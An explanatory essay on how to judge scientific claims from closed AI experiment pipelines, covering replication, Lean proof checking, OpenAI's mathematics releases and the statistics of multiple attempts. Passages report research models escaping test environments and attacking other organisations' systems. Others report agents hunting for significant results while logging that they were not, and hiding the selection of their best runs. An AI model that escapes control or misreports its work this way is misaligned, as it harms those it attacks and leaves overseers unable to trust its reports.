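# Checking scientific claims when only one actor can run the automated experiment

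## Why repetition matters, and what is lost when only one party can do it

Scientists generally trust a finding more once someone other than its discoverer has obtained it too. But some findings now come from experiments that only one party, the sole operator, can run. For example, a company builds a pipeline (a chain of models, code, data and machines that plans, runs and analyses experiments with little human work) and publishes the results. The model may be unreleased, the data private, or the computing too expensive for any university. Reviewers, editors and readers then have to decide how far to believe a result they cannot repeat.

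In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial published in *Science* in August 2026, Thorsten Holz argued that the findings that matter most about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, are the hardest to verify. Results from tests of unreleased models and from containment experiments mostly stay inside the companies that produce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that some of their research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but held that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

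Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident on their own. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were behind it. But Hugging Face could not run the experiment again to find out how often such a model escapes, or under what instructions, because that requires OpenAI's model and set-up.

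### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

"Repeating" a result can mean several things, and the National Academies found in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) that disciplines use the terms for it in contradictory ways. To see the differences, suppose a company uses a pipeline to train forty small models, half of them on data cleaned by a new filter, and to test each model on 1,000 questions. The company reports that the filter cut the share of false answers from 12 percent to 9 percent.

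Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and analysis. An outsider runs the company's script on its file of 40,000 graded answers and checks whether it produces a 12 and a 9. In many cases, the outsider's output should match the company's almost to the last digit. This catches slips and missing files, but it doesn't test whether the answers were graded honestly.

Reanalysis means analyzing existing data again, possibly with a different method. The outsider notices that the script counts refusals as true answers, thinks this is unreasonable, excludes the refusals, and gets 12 and 11.

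Replication means getting a consistent result from newly collected data. Another laboratory would build the filter, train forty models of its own and ask them new questions. This check has the best chance of exposing a fluke in the original training runs or a made-up file, but no other laboratory can do it when only one actor can run the experiment.

Published work fails all of these checks fairly often. The best recent figures come from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the results:

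- **Reproduction:** the data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that the teams tested, 54 percent reproduced precisely and 74 percent at least approximately.
- **Reanalysis** (SCORE's word is robustness): at least five analysts reworked each of 100 papers in their own way. About 74 percent of their analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 percent landed within a narrow band around the original effect size.
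- **Replication:** 49 percent of 164 papers held up by the usual criterion, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10.

These are mostly studies of people, and the rates for AI experiments could be quite different. The finding more likely to carry over is that the various measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. It is useful for a company to share its data and code and have its results reproduced from them, but outsiders should not treat this as a prediction of whether a replication would succeed.

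Replication is also difficult because no replication is exact. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Whether a replication should use Obama again or the current president depends on which features of the stimulus the original claim needed. When the new result differs, people reasonably argue about whether the new study was a replication at all. Anyone who repeats an AI experiment on a newer model because the company has retired the old one faces the same argument.

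### What peer review does, and what the threat of repetition does

When most readers call a result "checked", they mean it has passed peer review. Anonymous experts scrutinise a manuscript before a journal publishes it. This helps to keep the written record accurate, though problems slip through, as Kaurov and Oreskes (2025) acknowledge in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*. Reviewers can object that the method doesn't support the conclusion or that the statistics are wrong for the design, or they can ask for another analysis. They work from the report and do not ordinarily rerun the work, although some journals have begun to require reproduction checks before publication.

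Rerunning an analysis can reveal problems that a reader of the paper would miss. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 percent of the articles when they started from each article's final dataset, but only 28.4 percent when they started from the raw data. For 37.3 percent, they could not reproduce the results at all. Most of the problems arose before the final analysis, when researchers clean the data, drop some cases and construct the variables. In an automated pipeline, the machine performs those steps, and a reviewer sees whatever description of them the company chooses to supply.

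Similar results appear in economics on a larger scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published files behind 4,452 articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may not affect an article's main conclusion, so the flagged articles are not necessarily wrong. The study also shows how easy reproduction has become when the files are public.

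Few scientists spend their time repeating other people's work, because the rewards go to novelty. The possibility that someone might do it still matters. Take a researcher tempted to invent a result. Call the gain from publishing it G and the loss if the truth comes out L. Let q be the chance that anybody repeats the work, and d the chance that a repetition exposes the invention. Cheating stops paying once

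q × d × L > G.

With q at 5 percent and d at 80 percent, the loss has to be more than 25 times the gain, which is plausible when the gain is one paper and the loss is a career. The same calculation applies to carelessness, since a researcher who expects strangers to open the files will double-check the column labels. For a sole operator, q is close to zero, so even a ruinous penalty deters very little. q isn't exactly zero, because employees talk and a rival may eventually build something similar enough to test the claim.

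The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, found higher reproducibility in papers from journals that require data sharing. Authors may take more care when they know the files will be public, or careful authors may prefer those journals. Shared files also make checking easier, however careful the authors were. In SCORE, approximate reproduction succeeded for 91 percent of papers with shared data and code, against 38 percent where the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

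### Why only one party can run the experiment

Secrecy is the obvious reason why outsiders can't repeat an experiment. Companies guard their code, data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) from competitors. Ivan Jarić of the University of Paris-Saclay, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand*, says that private owners of research tools deliberately limit access for commercial reasons. Some of this secrecy is defensible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, treats many safety and security details as legitimately confidential and proposes giving auditors secure access to them.

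A contract can remove secrecy for a named checker, though not for the public. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent case in which an outside institute tested a Google model inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that kept both the weights and the test questions confidential. But a contract can also give the owner the right to redact the checker's report, so readers may still not see everything the checker found.

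Sometimes only one party can run an experiment because repeating it costs too much. More funding would solve this, but often nobody has the money. Particle physicists have lived with this problem for decades. The two largest collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider have more than 3,000 physicists each, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021), and no one is going to build a second collider to check their results. In AI, some of the limits on access are the owner's choice, and a better agreement with outside testers would fix them. These testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on use, and reach the cap before they can do anything thorough, as Axios reports in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

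Some experiments are too dangerous to repeat widely. Nobody should want ten universities independently repeating the experiments in which models broke into other organisations' systems, and more money would only make the repetitions larger. A contract can let one more person check the work inside the protected laboratory without creating the same danger elsewhere.

Medical records and users' conversations raise a privacy problem because they concern people who never agreed to let a stranger read them. A contract between the company and a checker can't supply that consent, but where the law allows, it can provide for supervised access or a version of the data with identifying details removed.

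The last reason is that the model may no longer exist. Companies withdraw models, or change them and keep the name. If the company has stored the old weights, the obstacle is ordinary secrecy, and a contract granting access can remove it. If it has deleted them, nobody can repeat the experiment at any price. A contract could have helped only if it had been signed before the deletion and required the company to keep a copy.

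### Hardwig on testimony

Even in normal science, researchers rely on work they have not checked themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes an experiment at Stanford's linear accelerator on charm particles, which are subatomic and very short-lived. The work took about 280 person-years, and the resulting paper had ninety-nine authors. Some had modified the accelerator, others had analysed a share of the data, and none had the expertise to do it all or would have lived long enough. Each believed the published figure largely because colleagues had said their own parts were sound.

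Hardwig argued that if knowing something requires having the evidence for it oneself, then none of the ninety-nine knew that their own paper's conclusion was true. So either a person can know something from other people's evidence, or the knowledge belongs only to the group. Either way, trust is part of the method. Hardwig thought this trust was rational, since someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have fewer and worse beliefs.

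Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Fricker, have answered that such trust need not be blind. A listener can look for independent confirmation of a report, signs that the speaker is sincere and competent, and the speaker's record of being right. This answer works well for most of science but is noticeably weaker when there is a sole operator. By definition, no one else can run a second experiment to confirm the result. The company's commercial interest in the result makes its sincerity harder to judge. Its track record can include only earlier claims that outsiders were eventually able to test.

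An automated pipeline also leaves a gap in the chain that Hardwig did not have to consider. Each physicist's word was backed by a person who had done the work, but the company's own staff may know about the experiment only from the machine's output.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that repetition settles less than people think, even when outsiders can repeat the experiment. His main case was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that large aluminium bars, fitted with sensitive detectors, were picking up gravitational waves. Other groups built bars and mostly found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were bad. To judge the detectors, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle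 the experimenters' regress, and held that in Weber's case something besides the data, such as reputation and persuasion, had to break it.

The regress arises only when the right answer is in dispute, which is common for new findings. Collins had also studied the building of a type of laser, where everyone agreed on what counted as success because a working laser could vaporise concrete.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had broken the circle with good reasons. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding pulses of known energy into the bars, and the detectors picked them up. Weber's preferred method of analysis did worse at finding such pulses. The critics then tried his method on their own data and still saw no waves. They also found mistakes in his work. Weber had reported signals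 arriving simultaneously at his own detector and at another laboratory's, but the two recordings used different time zones and were actually four hours apart.

Collins replied that a calibration pulse can stand in for a gravitational wave only if the two are alike, and nobody had yet seen a gravitational wave. That is a fair objection to calibration alone, but it is much weaker against the evidence as a whole, which includes a time-zone error that can be understood without any theory of gravity. Franklin has the better argument about Weber, but it depends on other groups having run their own bar detectors and on Weber having shared data with people who wanted to prove him wrong. A sole operator can calibrate as carefully as anyone, but outsiders have to rely on the operator's own account of the calibration.

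### The air pump

Science faced a similar problem near its beginning. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Robert Boyle tried to establish facts about air with an air pump in the 1660s, when only a handful of pumps existed in Europe. The pump was expensive, it leaked, and it needed constant attention. Shapin and Schaffer found that written descriptions alone were not enough to build one. The people who succeeded had seen a pump at work or had help from someone who had.

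Boyle encouraged others to repeat his experiments, but few could, so he relied on two substitutes. First, he performed trials before an audience and named its respectable members in print, much as a court would want to know who had seen an event. Second, he wrote long, fussy reports, with careful engravings of the apparatus and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could picture the scene well enough to feel like witnesses too. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing. It must have persuaded readers partly because few people would bother to invent so much tedious detail. That inference is much weaker today, when a language model can produce forty pages of such detail in a few minutes.

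The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that Boyle's pump leaked, so whatever happened inside it did not happen in a vacuum. He also argued that the Royal Society, the London body where Boyle's allies met, was not as public as it claimed. In a dialogue he wrote in 1661, one speaker asks whether anyone who wishes may come and give an opinion on the experiments, and the other replies that they may not. Shapin and Schaffer take this objection seriously, and so should anyone who reads that "external experts" have observed a company's experiment, because it matters who picked the experts.

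Even the few pump owners found it hard to agree. Christiaan Huygens had seen Boyle's experiments in London and built his own pump in the Netherlands. He found that water carefully purged of air stayed up in its tube when he pumped out the surrounding air, although by Boyle's account it should have fallen. Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump was faulty, but Huygens thought the effect showed that it was working well. They could not resolve the disagreement by letter. In 1663 Huygens travelled to London, and the water stayed up in Boyle's pump as well.

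## Separating what outsiders can check from what they cannot

Huygens had to travel to London because the effect he and Boyle disagreed about happened only inside an air pump. If they had disagreed about a geometry proof, Boyle could have mailed it. A report from a closed pipeline usually contains both things the company can hand over and things that happened only on its machines. A reader should separate the two before deciding whether to believe the result.

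### Four kinds of claim

Some claims concern an object that anyone can examine, such as a proof, a program or a molecule. Outsiders can best check these claims by reading the proof, running the program on inputs the company didn't choose, or making the molecule and testing it. They don't need to know where the object came from, because a program can sort lists correctly even if its makers lied about how they wrote it.

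Other claims report a measurement, such as an error rate. The best check is replication by another laboratory. If only the company can run the experiment, an outsider may still be able to take the measurement at the company's facility or reanalyse the raw data.

Process claims describe how a result was produced, such as that the AI worked alone, that it cost $2,000, or that it solved one problem in ten. They are hard to check afterwards because a finished proof looks the same however many failures came before it. The best evidence afterwards is the run logs, the complete record of what a pipeline did, if the company can't have edited them. It is better still for outsiders to set the task in advance. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by experts in the relevant fields, and published its attempts in *Our First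 Proof submissions* (2026). Everyone knew there were ten problems, so OpenAI couldn't quietly drop the ones its model failed to solve. Outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word for how many tries the model had at each problem.

Finally, a company may report that it looked for something and did not find it, such as side effects of a new method or an earlier paper containing its proof. The value of that report depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an old paper already contains the proof. If the search would find such a paper nine times out of ten, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If the search would find it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 15 percent. The best check is to test the search by hiding something for it to find, much as Weber's critics fed known pulses into their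 detectors. A second search by someone else also helps, preferably someone who wants to find something.

Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had located existing papers that solved them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The solutions were sound, but the claim that they were new was false.

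### OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the results came from a model it had not released. Anyone could read the proofs, but nobody outside the company could run the model again.

Some of the proofs contained errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal in frontier mathematics. They also note that the release's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem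 for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release, so checking the theorem requires checking those results too. All of these faults are in public documents, so a competent mathematician can find them without OpenAI's help.

Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's claims about how it produced the results. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. It also said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. These claims may well be true, but OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Even a full set of prompts wouldn't show whether an employee had picked the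 promising problems or rejected the bad drafts.

Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI for the success rate. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Progress on 372 of them is a rate of about 9 percent. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI counted only 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for full solutions is about 6 percent. They also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 percent. The two sets of problems may have been very different, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gap that explains.

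In August 2026, OpenAI released ten proofs and said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. If that was right, and if the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent up to $100,000 per solved problem. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute the rumour by checking the ten proofs.

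If each of the 4,000 problems in the October release used three hours of computing, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing for each problem on which it made progress. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the three hours is an average over results, and the model may have spent more or less time on problems where it made no progress.

The day after the release, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, architecture, training or failure rate. This is slightly overstated, because the count of 4,000 gives some information about failures. But Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, is right that outsiders can't tell from the proofs alone whether the model is a step towards general intelligence or a system tuned for a field where a computer can check the answers.

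None of this affects whether the theorems are true, since a valid proof is valid even if the model needed a million attempts to find it. Measurements are different, because undisclosed attempts (runs that the company left out of the report) can make a lucky result look like a discovery. Proofs that only people have read fall in between. A model that writes thousands of arguments will write some wrong ones that look right, and those are the wrong ones most likely to survive the company's screening. A large number of attempts is therefore a reason to read such a proof more carefully.

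### What Lean checks

Many of the October manuscripts came with a proof written in Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean has a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib.

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. It applies the same check whether a model or a person wrote the proof. Readers don't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

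But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a statement about all "natural numbers" a, b and c. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

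People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, which would be correct but wouldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

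Sometimes the code covers a smaller theorem than the paper does. By Xena's count, about 45 percent of the October papers came with some Lean code, and of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. (OpenAI had not said that it did.) In one paper, the model proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is a corollary from that paper. A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture rules out a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, the structure needed for calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists.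 That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the manuscripts also state that infinitely many exist, and a reader who wants to rely on that claim needs more than the proof for one.

Comparing the statements can be easy or very hard. One of the October results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues found that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A mathematician who knows Lean can check those lines quickly. A much harder case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which the AI company Axiom formalised. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest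 of them carefully. Xena considers the fact that a proof exists to be the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because leaving a group off the list by mistake would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much.

Someone also has to run the checker, which can take more memory than an outsider has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked Xena's author to look at the code. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A careful reviewer will also check which axioms the proof uses, because a file can assume its conclusion as an axiom. Lean itself can also have bugs. Xena mentions a recent soundness bug, the type of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof.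 Running the proof through an independently written kernel greatly reduces that risk.

A company can make all this much easier. For the August release, OpenAI supplied a file that lists twelve main results, where each appears in the code, and which axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader then has twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages to referee. By mid-November, nobody had systematically done this comparison for the October release, although Xena had no reason to expect it to find problems.

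### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Another of OpenAI's results shows how much outsiders can check without the model. Multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. Its exponent, ω, is the smallest number such that, for any t above ω, some method can multiply two n-by-n matrices in at most a constant times nᵗ steps. The school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.81 steps. Decades of further work lowered the best known exponent to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

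In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. For matrices with a thousand rows, that replaces a billion steps with about 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous in practice. Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. By the end of the month, Shpilka had reworked the method and written out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Pass and Shpilka could do this because the method was an object in the sense above, so once it was public, nobody needed the model that had found it.

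Before there was a proof, saying that no matrix multiplication method beats an exponent of 9/4 would have meant only that nobody had found one. A long-standing conjecture held that the true exponent was 2. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no faster method exists. Anyone can now check the claim by examining the proof, which is possible in mathematics but very rare elsewhere. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof as partial, so anyone citing another statement from OpenAI's 111-page paper would need to check whether the code covers it.

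Outsiders still can't check whether the model found the method by itself. Pass's proof, though excellent evidence about matrices, doesn't indicate how much OpenAI's staff contributed.

### Mossel's four conditions

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel proposes a much stricter standard. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), first circulated as *The Refutability Gap*, he argues that a discovery attributed to an AI system should count as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the exact training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the complete log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery. He bases this on Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. Without the training data, outsiders cannot rule out that the model copied the answer from them, and without the log they cannot tell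 how much the human contributed.

The four conditions are far too strict as a test of whether a discovery is true. OpenAI's matrix result meets none of them in full, and it is still a theorem. Anyone could also have tried to refute it by looking for an error from the day OpenAI posted it. The sign error in October shows that such refutations do happen.

Mossel's own examples also show that outsiders can check an AI's results by examining them directly, without a log of how the AI worked. In 2023, researchers announced that an AI system called GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, later showed that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer showed that standard search methods could find some of the "new" matrix algorithms credited to DeepMind's AlphaTensor.

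The demand makes much more sense for the claims that mainly concern Mossel, that a model *reasoned* its way to something new. Those are claims about process, and they often come with a claim that a search found nothing. In the failure Mossel describes, a model tells its user that it searched and could not find the result, and the user then announces that the result is new. Searchable training data would help here, although Mossel concedes that an old result may be hard to recognise if it appears in another language or formulation. The risk also varies a lot between problems. An existing proof was missed in this way for an obscure Erdős problem, but it is hard to believe that a proof of the 9/4 exponent sat unnoticed in somebody's training data while specialists worked on the question for decades.

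Lean can help check whether a result is correct, but not whether it gives proper credit, because it cannot detect a missing citation. After the August release, mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper.

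Even for process claims, the four conditions are incomplete. Mossel asks only for the log that led to the discovery, so a company could publish it in full without disclosing its failed attempts. Elsewhere in the paper, Mossel argues that nobody can judge efficiency without seeing every attempt, and disclosing every attempt should be a fifth condition. The conditions are also hard to meet in practice, because none of the major commercial models comes with its training data. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception, since their data, training procedure and the models themselves are public. An editor who applied the rule strictly would have to reject nearly everything from the leading companies, including proofs that a computer has already checked.

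### A finding with no proof attached

Most findings from automated pipelines are experimental results, not theorems. In a hypothetical example, a company reports that its closed pipeline tested a new training method on a language model, and that the method cut the share of answers with invented citations from 12 percent to 9 percent. The test compared 1,000 answers from a model trained the old way with 1,000 from a model trained the new way. The company also says the pipeline planned and ran the test without human help and found no loss of accuracy.

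| Part of the report | Kind of claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| These 2,000 answers contain 120 and 90 with invented citations | Object, if the company publishes the answers | Look up every citation and recount |
| The new method lowers the rate from 12 to 9 percent | Measurement | Redo the statistics, but not produce new answers |
| The pipeline worked without human help | Process | Read whatever records the company releases |
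| Accuracy did not suffer | Nothing found | Ask what the tests covered and how small a loss they could detect |

Outsiders could use the published answers to check whether each cited paper exists, and a patient librarian could settle most cases. But outsiders couldn't tell from the answers whether the company had published all of them, or whether both models had received the same questions.

Readers care about the measurement, but it is fragile. The difference is 30 answers in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.7 points. If the graders missed just four invented citations in the new arm, the result would no longer pass the usual test of statistical significance once they were counted. Because each arm has only one model, the interval covers chance variation in the models' answers but not in their training, which might have produced a better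 model without any new method.

An outsider can confirm that 120 minus 90 is 30, but there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for confirming that the company's model gave the answers behind those numbers. If the company keeps the answers private, outsiders must also take its word for the 120 and the 90.

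## Fixing the analysis and counting the attempts in advance

Suppose the company in the example graded its answers honestly, so that its counts of 120 and 90 invented citations per 1,000 answers are right. A reader still can't tell how impressive the difference is without knowing how many other methods the company tried.

### The arithmetic of forty attempts

The usual test estimates how often a difference this large would turn up if the new method had no effect. The combined rate in the two arms is 10.5 percent, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(0.105 × 0.895 × 2/1,000), or about 1.37 percentage points. The observed fall of 3 points is 2.19 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 1.43 percent of the time, which is the one-sided p-value.

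Now suppose the pipeline tried forty methods, none of which works, and the company reported only the best. The chance that at least one looks as good as the result in the example is

1 − (1 − 0.0143)^40 ≈ 0.44.

A company that tests forty worthless methods has a 44 percent chance of getting at least one result with a p-value of 0.014 or lower, which it can then publish. The published p-value is the same whether the company tried one method or forty.

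The 44 percent assumes that the forty comparisons are independent. If the company compared all forty new models with the same 1,000 answers from the old one, the results would tend to rise and fall together, and the chance would drop to about 20 percent. A reader therefore needs to know how the attempts were related as well as how many there were. Dividing the threshold by the number of attempts is a cruder correction, but it is safe whether or not the comparisons are independent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent across forty attempts, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.00125. A new model would then need 79 or fewer invented citations, so 90 would be too many.

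Scientists left out failed attempts long before AI, but the time and money each attempt took limited how many they could make. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on AI agents remove this limit. Like experiments on people, they leave the researcher many choices, such as the prompt, the model and the treatment of refusals, but they are cheap to rerun. Standard AI benchmarks are also cheap to rerun but leave few choices. Vaccaro ran 2,430 defensible versions of a simple experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

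Reanalysing existing data is cheaper still. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse public datasets. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so forty agents would cost about $67.

### What agents do when someone wants a finding

The best evidence that agents search for significance comes from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect. They asked agents for a compelling, defensible finding and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression. Four frontier agents reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 54 to 98 percent of runs, whereas a test fixed in advance would produce one about 5 percent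 of the time.

The agents' code was mostly fine. When the researchers ran analyses written by one agent, GPT-6-Luna, on fresh simulated data, about 5 percent came out significant, which is the expected rate. But the agent had picked the analysis that happened to look good on the data it had.

An agent may do this while recording that it isn't. In another of their tests, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions about welfare and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It had written in its log that looking at the other questions was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". A reviewer shouldn't take such a note as evidence that no selection occurred.

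Because an agent is a program, its operator can measure the selection by running it again. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many random subsamples of the data and sort them by whether the original analysis looks at least as good on them as it did at first. They then give the subsamples to fresh copies of the agent. If *a* is the share of copies that choose the original analysis where it looks good, and *b* is the share that choose it where it looks worse, then

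corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

In the welfare example, the copies chose the original analysis on 79 of 500 good-looking subsamples and on 32 of 500 others. Correcting for this difference raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98 percent to about 5 percent.

This is a clever method, and a company could reasonably run it before publishing. But it took 640 reruns per finding to get that 5 percent, and only the operator of a closed pipeline can do the reruns. The method also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, and it misses more real effects than a plan does. When the researchers gave the programme a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a test chosen in advance detected it 79 percent of the time, while the corrected test detected it only about half the time.

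Reviewers are unlikely to catch the selection by reading the final report. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs, such as being for or against immigration, and the agents tended to reach conclusions that matched. But an AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they saw. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the effect of assigned beliefs disappeared with newer models, but that doesn't make the reports any easier to judge.

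*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the closest case to the company's experiment, a test called InnovationEval. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The task did not allow this selection, and correcting for it removed most of the claimed improvement. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a review of agents' logs and code from two research projects that found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Those agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents misreport experiments. The instructions probably also matter a lot, because a pipeline asked for something publishable is likely to produce it.

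### Local and global significance

Particle physicists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often look for a new particle without knowing its mass. They plot how many collisions produced each mass and look for a bump above the smooth background. The local p-value is the chance that the background alone would produce a bump that large at that particular mass. The global p-value is the chance that it would produce one anywhere in the range they searched. Junk and Lyons call the difference the look-elsewhere effect. In the company's example, the local p-value is 1.4 percent and the global p-value is 44 percent.

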